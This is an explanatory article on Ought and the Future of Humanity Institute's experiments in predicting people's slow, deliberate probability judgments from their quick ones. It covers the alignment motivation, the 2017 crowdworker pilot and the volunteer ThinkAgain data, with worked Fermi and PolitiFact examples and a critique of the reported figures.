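# Ought's experiments on predicting slow human judgments from fast ones

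## What were the experiments meant to find out?

Predicting Slow Judgments was a machine-learning project by Ought, a non-profit in San Francisco, and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research institute at the University of Oxford. Its researchers wanted to know whether a model could predict what a person will conclude after long thought or research, using training data that consists mostly of quick guesses. They asked several hundred people questions, recorded each person's answers after a few seconds and again after several minutes, and trained models to predict the later answers. The idea dates from 2016. Work stopped in July 2018, and the researchers considered the resulting dataset a poor testbed.

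Owain Evans, who worked on the project at Oxford, explained the idea with a political claim in *Predicting Slow Judgment*, the slides for a December 2017 talk. In a 2012 interview, Mitt Romney said that as governor of Massachusetts he had done more than slow the growth of the state's government: "we actually cut it." Most people can only guess at first whether that is true. Evans imagines a person called Alice looking into it, with made-up numbers for her estimates. She gives the claim a 50% chance of being true after 20 seconds, 40% after 60 seconds, 20% after 320 seconds, and 25% after 540 seconds. After long research, perhaps five days, she gives it 0%. Evans also has Alice judge three other statements.

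| Statement | 20 s | 60 s | 320 s | 540 s | After long research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romney cut Massachusetts government | 50% | 40% | 20% | 25% | 0% |
| Rubio skipped 18 defence votes | 50% | 55% | 55% | 90% | 100% |
| The Keynesian response is right | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Obama will enforce Sharia law | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

To be useful, a model that predicts the last column from the earlier ones would have to learn when to trust an early guess, because this differs from row to row. On Sharia law, Alice's first guess is already her final answer, so further research would waste money. On Keynesian economics, her answers over nine minutes give no indication of her final one. On the Rubio claim, her answers are just as uninformative until somewhere between 320 and 540 seconds, when she presumably finds the voting record.

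### Fast and slow judgments

*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller et al., 2018), the project's final report, defines a fast judgment as one that takes roughly 30 seconds or less and comes easily to most people. A slow judgment may involve lengthy reasoning, research, experiments and discussion with others. The report notes that this distinction resembles the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's contrast between quick, intuitive System 1 thinking and slow, analytical System 2 thinking, but it defines its terms by time and the use of outside information, regardless of the mental process. For example, doing a sum in ten seconds is a fast judgment even though it involves analytical reasoning.

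With that definition, a countdown on a web page is enough to tell fast judgments from slow ones. Each judge, meaning a person who answered questions in the experiments, saw a statement and entered a probability that it was true. Judges worked under a series of time budgets, each setting the most time they could use before the app recorded an answer. The fast judgment is the probability a judge gives within the shortest budget, which was between 5 and 30 seconds depending on the experiment. The slow judgment is the probability the same judge gives at the end of the longest budget, after thinking or research. Judges could use less time than they had, so a "slow" judgment on an easy question sometimes took no longer than a fast one. Even the longest budgets totaled only four to nine minutes, far less than Alice's five days, which limits what we can learn from the results about serious deliberation.

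The questions came from two tasks. One used Fermi estimates, back-of-the-envelope comparisons such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. The other used political statements that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, had rated. The ground truth, the answer the researchers treated as correct, was a computed quantity for the Fermi estimates and PolitiFact's verdict for the political statements.

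Evans gave two reasons for predicting what Alice will think about Romney's claim rather than whether the claim is true. The slow judgments he ultimately cared about depend on preferences, which fact-checkers can't settle, and the PolitiFact verdicts are themselves expert judgments, some of them wrong. A third task, in which machine-learning researchers judged how useful a paper was for their own work, was closer to what interested him, but it produced too little data to use, leaving only two tasks, both about facts.

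Judges and models therefore had different targets, though the score was the same. Mean squared error is the average of the squared gap between a prediction and its target, and lower is better. For *N* predictions *p* with targets *y*:

MSE = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Judges tried to minimise the gap between their judgments and the ground truth. If Romney's claim is false, Alice's fast judgment of 50% has a squared error of 0.5² = 0.25, and her judgment of 25% at 540 seconds has one of 0.0625. Models were meant to minimise the gap between their predictions and the judge's slow judgment. If a model predicts 25% and Alice ends at 0%, its squared error is also 0.0625, even if Alice is wrong about Massachusetts.

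### The price of a label

In 2016 the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng offered a rule of thumb: if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or soon. Evans and colleagues were interested in tasks that require more thought. Their examples include a jury's verdict, a doctor's advice after a thorough examination, and a researcher's rating of a paper after careful reading.

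The difficulty lay partly in the tasks and partly in the data. A model learns best from many labelled examples, but here each label is a person's considered conclusion. According to Ought's project web page, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, one label can take up to five hours of deliberation and research. At that rate, a million labels would take five million hours, or about 2,500 years of full-time work. In five hours, a person could instead make 600 judgments of 30 seconds each. Ought therefore planned to collect many fast judgments and few slow ones, and to train on both.

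How useful fast judgments are for predicting slow ones depends on how the two are related. Evans and colleagues compared human thought to an "anytime" algorithm, which can be stopped at any moment and still return an answer, with better answers the longer it runs. After 30 seconds, a person can already give an answer in the right form, a probability, which carries some information about how sure they are. The researchers acknowledged that the comparison does not always hold, since someone halfway through a long calculation may have no idea of the result. Where it does hold, they argued, a fixed sum spent on a mix of fast and slow judgments may give more predictive power than the same sum spent on slow judgments alone. They wanted tasks where a first guess is informative but often uncertain or wrong, because if fast judgments always matched slow ones, nobody would need the slow ones.

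Other people's answers can also help with the prediction. Evans adds a second judge, Bob, who starts at 55% on the Romney claim and soon settles at 70%, while the target remains Alice's final answer. Collaborative filtering predicts a person's rating of an item from their other ratings and those of other people. Film services use it to guess how a customer would rate a film, treating the ratings as a large, mostly empty grid of people and films and filling in the gaps. Ought's problem adds time as a third dimension, with the most gaps among the slow judgments. Existing datasets of film ratings, reviewers' scores and court verdicts had no fast judgment to match each slow one. They also didn't record how long the thinking took, so a reviewer's score might reflect ten minutes' work or two hours'. The team therefore had to collect its own data.

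### Why an AI system would need such predictions

The authors wanted to improve recommendations and speed up fact-checking, but they also had a reason from AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that act as people want even as they grow more capable. Evans built on a proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano for "approval-directed" agents. Such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each action available to it, then takes the one with the highest estimate. In Evans's version, the agent predicts the rating the overseer would give after, say, five days of thinking about progress on the task, safety constraints and long-term consequences.

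An overseer can't spend five days judging each action of a personal assistant, so the assistant has to act on predictions of what the overseer would conclude. Any error in those predictions becomes an error in its actions.

The simpler course is to train the agent on something easy to measure. Evans lists quick human reactions, advertising revenue, stock prices and hand-written reward functions. All of these correlate to some degree with what people would approve of on reflection, they don't require hard-to-collect labels, and standard methods handle them well. Optimising such a signal may serve the slow judgment well at first, but Evans worried that the two would ultimately diverge.

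Evans and colleagues illustrate this with a student looking for video lectures. A site that ranks lectures by clicks and likes relies mostly on fast judgments. These are enough to reject an inaudible or off-topic lecture, which a careful viewer would reject too. But a lecture full of errors can look excellent for the first 30 seconds, and only somebody who tracks down the sources will find the errors. The harder a system searches for whatever earns clicks, the more it will turn up lectures whose appeal lies in the first impression. Users sometimes want what they would value after a slow judgment, for study or for a business decision, and somebody still has to work out how to train a system for those occasions. Evans and colleagues make this argument while granting that such sites aim to entertain and that fast judgments predict entertainment well.

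The experiments could show whether slow judgments can be predicted at all from mostly fast ones, which the larger scheme assumes. They did not test the claim about divergence, because Evans kept the problem tractable by recasting it as prediction on a fixed set of statements, with no agent choosing actions and nothing searching for falsehoods that look true at a glance. Evans also wanted the method to be competitive with training on easy-to-collect signals. It should need a training set of similar size, run at similar speed once deployed, and not take twenty times as long to train. A safer method that fails on those counts would probably lose out to training on those signals.

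The argument shifts slightly in the 2018 report, from approval to imitation. A system could make each decision as a human would, but the authors consider this promising only if it imitates people's deliberate judgments. Making thousands of these judgments per second might give the system superhuman ability while a person could still follow each step.

### Calibration and distillation

Both tasks are plausibly AI-complete, meaning that solving their general version would require human-level intelligence. A new Fermi question can draw on any fact about the world (for example, estimating the mass of the atmosphere), and a political statement can be about anything from the economy to global warming. Evans hoped that fast judgments would ease both this difficulty and the shortage of labels. In training, they substitute for missing slow judgments. When the model is later given a new statement,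 it can use Alice's 20-second guess and has less to work out about what the statement means. The drawback is that a person then has to spend 20 seconds on every new question.

Evans and colleagues still did not expect high accuracy. They wanted algorithms that "know what they know", making confident predictions where the data contain a pattern they can learn and suitably uncertain ones elsewhere. This requires calibration, which means that stated confidence matches how often the predictions are right. About 90% of the claims a calibrated forecaster makes with 90% confidence are true. Calibration alone does not make predictions useful. If half the statements in a set are true, someone who answers 50% to every question is perfectly calibrated, but the answers don't help anyone tell which statements are true.

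Mean squared error favors predictions that reflect a model's uncertainty. Suppose Alice is equally likely to end at 0% or at 100%, and the model can't tell which. Predicting 50% always gives a squared error of 0.25, while predicting 0% gives either 0 or 1, for an average of 0.5. But the score combines calibration with accuracy, and the authors published no separate measure of their models' calibration.

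Ought wanted calibration for safety, and wanted it to hold under distribution shift, when a system is given cases unlike those it was trained on. No system will always find the best action in a new situation, but one whose uncertainty rises when it should can fall back on an action known to be safe or ask a human for guidance, while an overconfident system would go ahead. Evans and colleagues also left this part of the aim largely untested, because they drew their test cases at random from the same pool as the training data, with many of the same judges and questions in both.

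The project was also meant to prepare for a specific training scheme called iterated distillation and amplification. Amplification makes a judge more capable by providing help, such as assistants that answer sub-questions. Distillation trains a fast model to reproduce the output of that slower, more careful process. The fast model can then serve as the assistant in the next round, so that the judge has better help and gives better answers for the next model to learn from. Evans compared the scheme to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, in which a neural network also learned to imitate the results of a slow search through possible moves.

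In the early rounds, when the help is still weak, an amplified judge is little more than a person who takes time to think. Distilling that judge's answers is then nearly the same problem as predicting slow judgments. Ought described the project as a simplified test domain and hoped that algorithms developed on Fermi estimates and political claims would carry over to the real scheme. This was a guess, and doubts about it later contributed to the decision to stop.

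### People, money and dates

The project grew out of Evans's research on inferring people's preferences from their choices, allowing for the fact that people procrastinate and plan badly. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds work on AI safety, had backed that research. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, a page on the institute's website from September of that year, gives the recommended amount as $227,212, which covered the whole programme on human values and not only the slow-judgment experiments. The page lists "Predicting Expensive Human Judgments from Cheap Signals", by Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and David Krueger, as ongoing work. They meant to devise concrete problems that other machine-learning researchers could tackle, and at that stage they were also considering active learning, in which the algorithm selects the examples worth labelling.

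Data collection seems to have begun about a year later. In its update for the third quarter of 2017, the Future of Humanity Institute (2017) mentioned that Evans had started a new project with Stuhlmüller, Ryan Carey, Girish Sastry and Neal Jean, an intern from Stanford. The update did not name the project, but Evans's slides list all four as collaborators, along with Andrew Schreiber and Chris Cundy. At the NIPS machine-learning conference on 9 December 2017, Evans presented results from a pilot with paid crowdworkers, whose quickest guesses proved informative. The talk, *Machine Learning for Human Deliberative Judgment* (2017), was part of a workshop on aligned AI, and NeurIPS's *Aligned Artificial Intelligence* page lists Krueger among the organisers.

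Ought was still very young. Stuhlmüller, who had worked in Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab, founded it to "leverage machine learning to help people think", in the words of Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)* (2018). Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $525,000 in May 2018 for the organisation as a whole.

The final report is dated 13 July 2018. Its seven authors are Evans, Cundy, Zachary Kenton and Thomas McGrath from Oxford, and Stuhlmüller, Carey and Schreiber from Ought. They acknowledge the Future of Life Institute's grant, credit Jean and Sastry with important early work, and thank Krueger and Christiano for conversations. Three days after the report, Ought (2018) announced in a progress update that it would hold off on further work.

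There is no sign that anyone resumed the project in 2019. At the end of December 2018, Ought (2018) reported that it was not actively working on any machine-learning projects and had spent the previous six months on factored cognition, which means answering a hard question by splitting it into small pieces, each handled by someone who does not see the whole. Ought's *What we do and why* (October 2019) describes the organisation's experiments and models in some detail but does not mention slow judgments. The nearest thing in it is a new set of numerical estimation questions, such as the weight of all the world's beards, which Ought was using to train the language model GPT-2 to break a question into parts. By then Evans had joined Ought as a research scientist, working on amplification and forecasting tools. Evans's *Curriculum Vitae* lists only one publication from the project, the July 2018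 report.

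## What did the 2017 pilot with paid crowdworkers find?

The team collected 37,562 judgments in the pilot and found its first evidence that quick guesses carry information about the right answer. Judges became more accurate when they had more time, but their mean squared error on the political statements rose because their confidence grew faster than their accuracy.

### Who took part and what they did

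The team recruited 250 people for each task through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online jobs, and screened out anyone who failed a standard reasoning test. These judges were 35 on average, with ages from 19 to 73, and about half had at least a bachelor's degree, according to pages Evans reproduces from a draft paper on the pilot.

Each task had 500 questions, half of them true. The political statements came from PolitiFact's database. For the Fermi task, a Python script generated the comparisons, some of which combined unrelated quantities, and computed the answers. One question was whether the production budget of *The Force Awakens* in millions of dollars, minus the value in cents of three dimes and two pennies, minus the top speed of a horsefly, was below 1,343. A judge who knows that films cost hundreds of millions of dollars, not billions, can answer this at once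 despite the arithmetic. Other questions, such as whether a bushpig weighs less than 99 kg, depend on a single fact that the judge has to estimate.

Fermi judges had a scratchpad for their working. PolitiFact judges had a restricted version of Google search, presumably to keep them from looking up the fact-checkers' verdict.

The time budgets were cumulative. A Fermi judge gave a first answer within 5 seconds, then had another 15 seconds to revise it, then another 60, then another 240. Every judge therefore answered each question four times.

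| | Fermi | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative time budgets | 5, 20, 80 and 320 s | 20, 60, 180 and 540 s |
| Questions per judge, average | 24 | 14 |
| Questions per judge, median | 11 | 10 |
| Questions per judge, maximum | 77 | 86 |
| Judges per question, average | 11 | 7 |

The averages and medians differ because the team started each judge with ten questions and offered another ten only if the judge had been right at least 70% of the time so far. At least half of the PolitiFact judges never got past their first ten. The more accurate judges, along with some lucky ones, therefore supplied a large share of the data. A person guessing at random on ten true-or-false questions gets seven or more right about 17% of the time.

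Everyone received a base payment plus a bonus that depended on their mean squared error, so exaggerated confidence would tend to lower a judge's pay.

Evans's slides give different figures for the PolitiFact data than the draft paper does. The slides list about 150 judges, 20,000 judgments and 11 judgments per question, while the draft's figures, 250 judges answering 14 questions four times each, imply only about 14,000 judgments. Evans does not explain the difference. Eleven per question is the draft's figure for the Fermi task, so the slides may give it here by mistake. The draft is internally consistent, since its averages for both tasks add up to roughly 38,000 judgments, close to its stated total.

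### What changed with more time

Evans measured accuracy by whether a judge's probability fell on the correct side of 50%. The base rate, used for comparison, is the accuracy a judge would get by always giving the more common answer.

| | Base rate | Quickest judgments | Slowest judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi | 51% | 59% | 79% |
| PolitiFact | 52% | 56% | 65% |

From these figures Evans concluded that even the quickest judgments were informative. The evidence is stronger for Fermi, where five-second judgments beat the base rate by eight percentage points, than for PolitiFact, where the lead was four points. How reliable that smaller lead is depends on whether the slide's labels, "mean of quickest judgment" and "mean of slowest judgment", refer to the average accuracy of individual answers or the accuracy of the judges' averaged answer to each question. If they mean the latter, each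 score is based on at most 500 questions, and chance alone could easily move it by two points or more. In that case, a typical judge would also have done worse than the table suggests, because averaging cancels out some individual errors.

Extra time raised accuracy by 20 points on Fermi but only nine on PolitiFact. The smaller gain on PolitiFact is a little surprising, since those judges had a search engine and up to nine minutes per claim. But most judges in both tasks used much less time than they had, and few PolitiFact judges used all of the longer periods. The 65% figure therefore reflects judgments that people were allowed nine minutes to make but usually made much faster.

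Judges' confidence changed more than their accuracy. Fermi judges mostly answered 50% at first and mostly 0% or 100% by the end. PolitiFact judges also grew more confident with time.

The judges rarely switched sides, though. The team counted a switch whenever a judge went from below 50% in one period to above 50% in the next, or the reverse.

| | Second period | Third period | Fourth period |
|---|---|---|---|
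| Fermi | 13% | 13% | 6% |
| PolitiFact | 12% | 11% | 5% |

Adding up each row shows that judges changed sides at most 32% of the time on Fermi and 28% on PolitiFact. This measure doesn't count the most common kind of movement, in which a judge starts at exactly 50% and then moves to, for example, 100%. Much of the thinking in the pilot seems to have turned "don't know" into a firm answer, and only occasionally overturned an answer the judge had already given.

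### More accurate, with a worse score

As judges took more time, their squared error tended to fall on the Fermi questions but rise on PolitiFact, even though their accuracy on PolitiFact improved. A made-up example shows how squared error and accuracy can rise together.

Suppose Alice judges 100 political statements. After 20 seconds on each, she is 60% confident in every answer and right on 56 of them. Her squared error is 0.4² = 0.16 for each statement she gets right and 0.6² = 0.36 for each one she gets wrong. Her mean squared error is 0.248, slightly better than the 0.25 she would get by answering 50% to everything. After some searching, she is right on 65 statements, but she is now 95% confident in every answer. Her squared error is 0.05² = 0.0025 for each correct answer and 0.95², or about 0.90, for each of the 35 wrong ones, so her mean squared error rises to 0.318.

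In general, if a judge is right a share *a* of the time and always states confidence *c* in the side they choose:

MSE = *a*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *a*)*c*² = *a*(1 − *a*) + (*c* − *a*)²

The first term on the right falls as accuracy rises above 50%. The second is the penalty for stating a confidence that differs from one's accuracy.

| | Share right (*a*) | Confidence (*c*) | *a*(1 − *a*) | (*c* − *a*)² | MSE |
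|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice at 20 s | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.246 | 0.002 | 0.248 |
| Alice after searching | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.228 | 0.090 | 0.318 |

If Alice had stated 65% confidence after searching, her score would have improved to 0.228. At 95% confidence, she would need to be right 72.5% of the time to match a person who always answers 50%. The slowest Fermi judgments exceeded that threshold, at 79%, while the slowest PolitiFact judgments fell short, at 65%. If judges were similarly confident in both tasks, this difference in accuracy alone could explain why the error fell for Fermi and rose for PolitiFact.

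The averages also hide large differences between judges. Evans divided the judges into five equal groups by accuracy and checked whether each group improved with time. Evans concluded that the top fifth improved on Fermi, but on PolitiFact even the top fifth did not improve after about 200 seconds.

Searching may itself have contributed to the overconfidence. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested the common advice to look up doubtful claims in five experiments, and found that searching can make misinformation seem more believable (*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*). The pilot can't show whether this happened on PolitiFact, because no judge had the extra time without the search tool. Accuracy rose overall, so time and searching together moved more answers to the correct side than to the wrong one.

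The PolitiFact result was awkward for the project because the reason for predicting slow judgments is that they are supposed to be better than fast ones, and so worth the expense. The slow PolitiFact judgments tended to be worse on the measure that set the judges' bonuses. A model that predicted them perfectly would also reproduce the judges' overconfidence.

### How to spend a fixed number of hours

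The pilot also tested the project's underlying idea that some mixtures of quick and slow judgments are more useful than others for the same amount of human time. The team fixed the total time, varied how much of it went to quick judgments, and trained a few simple models on the resulting data to predict the ground truth. One of the models used only features of the question's wording. During testing, the models could use quick human judgments about the test questions, and Evans listed working without them as a later task.

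To compare fast judgments with ground-truth labels, the team assumed that each ground-truth label took seven minutes of human work, as long as 84 five-second Fermi judgments or 21 twenty-second PolitiFact judgments. At that rate, labelling all 500 questions in a task would take about 58 hours. In reality, a script had produced the Fermi answers with almost no human work, and a professional fact-check may take far longer than seven minutes. A different assumption would change how many labels each mixture could include in the same amount of time.

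Evans compared two mixtures of judgments. The first had 9.8 of the quickest judgments for every slower one, and the second had 2.3. If a quick judgment took 5 seconds and a slower one took 80, for example, an hour would yield about 273 quick and 28 slower judgments in the first mixture, or 90 quick and 39 slower ones in the second.

Evans concluded that "time for research/calculation helps models", so the trade was worth making. The draft paper claims only that different ways of dividing the same amount of work lead to different performance. This more cautious version seems right, because each task had only 500 questions, as Evans noted on the slides. The comparison suggests that collecting almost nothing but quick judgments is a poor use of the work. But both mixtures contained more quick judgments than slow ones, so it can't show whether a mixture beats putting all the work into slow judgments,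 which was the hope behind the project.

Later research suggests that the best mixture of cheap and accurate labels depends on the budget. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) trained a language model first on cheap, unreliable labels and then on accurate ones. They priced an accurate label at $1 and a cheap one at $0.10, in an invented currency. Buying only cheap labels worked best with $64 or less, and buying only accurate ones worked best with $1,024 or more. At $256 and $512, a mixture did better than either kind alone. These thresholds don't carry over to Ought's data, because the cheap labels came from a small language model rather than hurried people, and the model being trained had already learned a great deal about the tasks. But they show why testing two mixtures is not enough to settle the question. Evans also varied the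 total hours, with about 2.5 quick judgments for each slow one, but finding the best division would require varying both the total and the mixture.

The value of a few expensive labels also depends on the model that uses them. In *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026) fill in a table much like Ought's grid of questions, people and times, but with AI systems, prompts and raters. They first use plentiful automated ratings to estimate what each system is good at and what each prompt requires. They then keep those estimates fixed and use a small number of human ratings to learn only how people weigh them. With as little as 10% of the human ratings, they could recover how people ranked the systems in different categories. Their automated ratings come from different raters than the human ratings, though, whereas Ought's fast judgments came from the same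 people at an earlier stage of their thinking.

### From the right answer to the judge's answer

Evans had defined the goal as predicting what Alice would conclude after long research. The pilot contained no such conclusions, so the team used the ground truth instead and treated it as the slowest judgment. This saved money because the answers already existed and the team had to collect only the quicker judgments. The substitute was reasonable for PolitiFact, where the verdict is the product of somebody's research, but less suitable for Fermi, where a script produced the answer and nobody had deliberated.

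In the main study, Evans and colleagues had their models predict the same judge's slow answer instead. They noted that one could still treat a PolitiFact verdict as an expert's especially slow judgment, but they did not try this.

The two targets can require opposite predictions. Suppose Alice researches a false statement for several minutes and ends up 90% sure that it is true. In the pilot, a model should predict that the statement is false. In the main study, the best prediction is 90%, and a prediction of 0% has a squared error of 0.81. A model in the main study therefore has to predict Alice's mistakes and overconfidence as well as what she knows.

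The change also made individual differences matter more. In the pilot, each question had one correct answer, and a judge's habits mattered only for deciding how far to trust that judge. In the main study, two judges could reach different answers to the same question, and a model had to predict each of them. This task is much closer to the film-rating problem from which the project borrowed its methods, and to the judgments about preferences that Evans ultimately cared about. The pilot's budget result therefore does not transfer directly. Slower judgments helped models predict the correct answer, but the team would have needed a new experiment to learn whether they help equally in predicting a particular person's conclusion.

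The team also switched its judges from paid crowdworkers to volunteers, after struggling to design payments that encouraged real effort without encouraging people to look up the Fermi answers.

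## What did the volunteers judge in the main experiment, and under what time limits?

The volunteers judged Fermi comparisons and political statements on ThinkAgain, a website that Ought built to collect the data. They answered each question three times, and the time limits for the three answers totaled a little over four minutes for a Fermi comparison and eight minutes for a political statement. The site also had a third game, in which machine-learning researchers rated papers.

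### Volunteers instead of paid workers

For Evans and colleagues, the problem with paying workers was that discouraging one kind of bad behaviour encouraged another. A worker can enter 50% for every question without thinking and still collect the base payment. A larger bonus for accuracy gives workers a reason to think, but also a reason to look up the Fermi answers.

For the main experiment, Ought used social media to recruit people who wanted to get better at judging probabilities. Instead of paying them, Ought offered feedback on their accuracy and calibration, and on whether these improved with practice. Volunteers therefore had much less reason to look up facts, such as the weight of a blue whale, or to answer 50% every time, since doing so would teach them nothing about their own calibration.

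The new arrangement also had drawbacks. People who practise probability judgments in their spare time are probably not typical of the public, and Evans and colleagues don't give their ages or education levels, although the draft paper on the pilot gave them for the crowdworkers. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) advertised that the games required no sign-up, which made them easy to start but also easy to leave. In each task, at least half the judges answered five questions or fewer.

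### Three answers to each question

The page showed the question, a form for entering a probability, and a bar that counted down the remaining time. On a Fermi question, the judge had 15 seconds to give a fast judgment. They could then change it over the next 60 seconds to give a medium judgment, and over another 180 seconds to give a slow one. For PolitiFact judges, the three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

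| Total time allowed | Fast | Medium | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi | 15 s | 75 s | 255 s |
| PolitiFact | 30 s | 120 s | 480 s |

In the pilot, judges answered four times and had only five seconds for their first answer to a Fermi question. Fifteen seconds is still short, because it includes time to read the question. Judges could also choose from only 20 probabilities, about one for every five percentage points.

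### A Fermi comparison worked by hand

One question was whether the weight in pounds of $600 in quarters, multiplied by the area of Canada in square miles, is less than 328,000,000. In 15 seconds, most people could do little more than read the question and enter an answer near 50%.

With another minute, a judge can break the problem into pieces. There are four quarters to the dollar, so $600 is 2,400 coins. Canada is a little larger than the United States, so its area might be about 4 million square miles. Dividing 328 million by 4 million gives 82, so the coins would have to weigh 82 pounds to reach the threshold. Each quarter would then weigh more than half an ounce, or about 15 grams. Anyone who has handled quarters will probably think that is too heavy, and can raise their probability to 85% or 90%.

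The remaining three minutes are enough to check the multiplication and reconsider the weaker guess. The judge was not allowed to look up either quantity, but the real figures are easy to find. According to the U.S. Mint's *Coin Specifications*, a quarter weighs 5.670 grams, so 2,400 of them weigh 13.6 kg, or 30 pounds. Statistics Canada's *International perspective* gives the country's total area as 9,984,670 square kilometres, which is about 3.86 million square miles. The product is therefore:

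30 × 3,860,000 ≈ 116,000,000

This is well under 328 million, so the statement is true. The threshold is nearly three times the real value, so a judge could overestimate one of the quantities by a factor of two and still answer correctly. But errors in both can lead to a wrong answer. Someone who thinks a quarter weighs half an ounce and Canada covers 5 million square miles will get 75 × 5,000,000 = 375 million and conclude that the statement is false.

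Another question was whether the population of Moscow, multiplied by the smaller angle in degrees between the hands of a clock at 1:45, is less than 15,000,000. It looks just as laborious but needs almost no work. The angle is 142.5 degrees, but a judge who knows that Moscow has more than 12 million people doesn't have to work that out. The statement could be true only if the hands were almost touching, and at 1:45 they are far apart. That judge can quickly give a confident answer and has no reason to change it, while a judge who starts multiplying may need all the available time to reach the same answer.

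Evans and colleagues banned looking things up because it would have made the Fermi task trivial. They had to rely largely on the volunteers' honesty, since a person at home with four minutes to answer could easily search the web.

### A political statement worked by searching

Volunteers judging PolitiFact statements could search the web and read the pages they found, and they saw some background information about each statement. In one statement, the Republican Party said that Charlie Crist, a former governor of Florida, was caught up in a fraud case for steering taxpayers' money to "a de facto Ponzi scheme".

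Suppose Alice knows nothing about Florida politics. The claim is specific, which suggests that somebody had a source for it, but it comes from Crist's opponents, so after 30 seconds she enters 50%. She uses her next 90 seconds to search, and finds a July 2014 headline from the *South Florida Business Journal*, "Florida lawsuit calls Digital Domain 'de facto Ponzi scheme.'" Digital Domain was a film-effects company that took $20 million from the state while Crist was governor, and went bankrupt in 2012. Alice moves to 75% because the lawsuit exists and uses those words.

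In the last six minutes, Alice may read further and lower her estimate to 15%. She might learn that the lawsuit mentions Crist by name 35 times but does not make him a defendant, and that an official inquiry ordered by his political rival Rick Scott found that no state official had broken any law or rule. Sherman (2014), in *Republican Party attacks Charlie Crist for Digital Domain mess*, gives this evidence and rates the claim False. Sherman also interviewed a former federal prosecutor, which a volunteer could not do in eight minutes. The prosecutor said that the company's borrowing did not fit the usual definition of a Ponzi scheme.

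Alice's probabilities are invented, but the evidence shows how a little research can mislead. The easiest page to find supports the claim, while the facts that undermine it are in longer documents. A model would predict Alice's slow judgment better from her fast judgment of 50% than from her medium judgment of 75%.

For other statements, a judge had to find figures from the time the statement was made, rather than later ones. Rob Portman, then running for the Senate, said that Ohio had lost over 100,000 more jobs since the government's economic stimulus passed in February 2009. Koff (2010), in *Portman uses new and improved job-loss number to criticize stimulus*, rated this True because official figures up to August 2010 showed 149,200 fewer jobs. In June 2010 Portman had put the loss at 150,000 and received only Half True, because the figures available then showed a loss of 127,900.

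Some statements also mix truth and falsehood. Mark Zaccaria, a candidate for Congress, said that his opponent James Langevin had voted to spend $3 billion "for a jet engine no one wants". Emery (2010) explains in *Zaccaria says Langevin voted to spend $3 billion for a jet engine* that Langevin did vote for the engine, and that the president and the defence secretary opposed it. But the bill provided $485 million, about a sixth of Zaccaria's figure, and 230 other members of the House voted the same way. PolitiFact rated the claim Barely True, a label it renamed Mostly False in 2011.

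PolitiFact uses six ratings, from True down to Pants on Fire, but the experiment scored each statement as either true or false. Evans and colleagues do not explain how they converted the ratings in between. A judge who found every relevant fact about the jet engine might enter 30% because the claim is partly right. If the claim was scored as false, that judge would do worse than someone who entered 0% without reading anything.

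They also leave open whether the search tool hid PolitiFact's own articles. In the pilot, judges used a restricted version of Google. If volunteers could reach PolitiFact's articles, some of their slow judgments may have come from looking up the verdict, and we could learn little from those judgments about how the volunteers weighed the evidence.

### Why the team chose these tasks

These examples fit the criteria that Evans and colleagues had set. They wanted tasks that were AI-complete, where first guesses were informative but fallible, and where a judge could make progress with extra minutes by breaking the problem down, as with the quarters, or by gathering evidence, as with the lawsuit.

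The last criterion was that a ground truth be available. The prediction problem doesn't require one, but it allowed the researchers to measure whether judges became more accurate with more time, and it allowed the site to give players feedback.

Evans described Fermi questions as pure thinking and calculation, related to maths, science and games. The PolitiFact task required research and interpreting language, which Evans compared to law and academic work. A method that succeeded on both tasks would have worked for two quite different kinds of judgment, each made over a few minutes.

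The existing datasets of reviews and verdicts were unsuitable because they contained no fast judgments. PolitiFact's own archive also lacks them. It contains Sherman's verdict on the claim about Crist, but no record of what Sherman would have guessed after 30 seconds.

The researchers knew of one dataset that recorded people's judgments under different time limits. It came from a study of images altered to fool both people and computer-vision systems. But recognising what is in a picture is not AI-complete, and even the slower judgments in that study were quick.

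### How much data the volunteers supplied

Ought's volunteers produced 26,551 judgments across the two tasks. Each time a judge answered a question, the site recorded a fast, a medium and a slow judgment, so a third of the total are slow.

| | Fermi | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| All judgments | 18,577 | 7,974 |
| Judges | 619 | 594 |
| Questions or statements | 2,379 | 1,769 |
| Slow judgments | about 6,192 | 2,658 |
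| Slow judgments per question | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Slow judgments per judge | 10.0 | 4.5 |

Evans and colleagues report more than 800 participants, but the judge counts for the two tasks add up to 1,213, so some people, up to about 400, must have played both games.

Having few slow judgments per question matters most for a method that predicts one person's answers from other people's. If 1,769 statements share 2,658 slow judgments, then at least about half of the statements have only one. When only one person has judged a statement, a model can't learn anything about it from other people's answers. In the pilot, an average of seven judges answered each political statement and 11 answered each Fermi question.

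The main experiment had many more questions than the pilot's 500 per task, so each question received fewer answers on average. The wide range was useful because a model that learns from the wording of questions needs many different ones. Fermi questions also took almost no effort to make, since they could be generated with a script that Ought included in its public repository. But volunteers' time was scarce, and each new question used some of it.

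The averages that Evans and colleagues report for each judge do not match their totals. They report that judges answered an average of 12.9 Fermi questions each and judged 6.4 political statements. At three judgments per question, 619 judges answering 12.9 questions each would have made about 24,000 Fermi judgments, but the reported total is 18,577. For PolitiFact, the same calculation gives about 11,400 judgments, but the reported total is 7,974.

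Another oddity in the PolitiFact figures is that the totals imply an average of 4.5 statements per judge, below the reported median of 5. That is possible, but it would be surprising here, because a few enthusiasts who answer dozens of questions usually pull the average above the median, as they did in the pilot.

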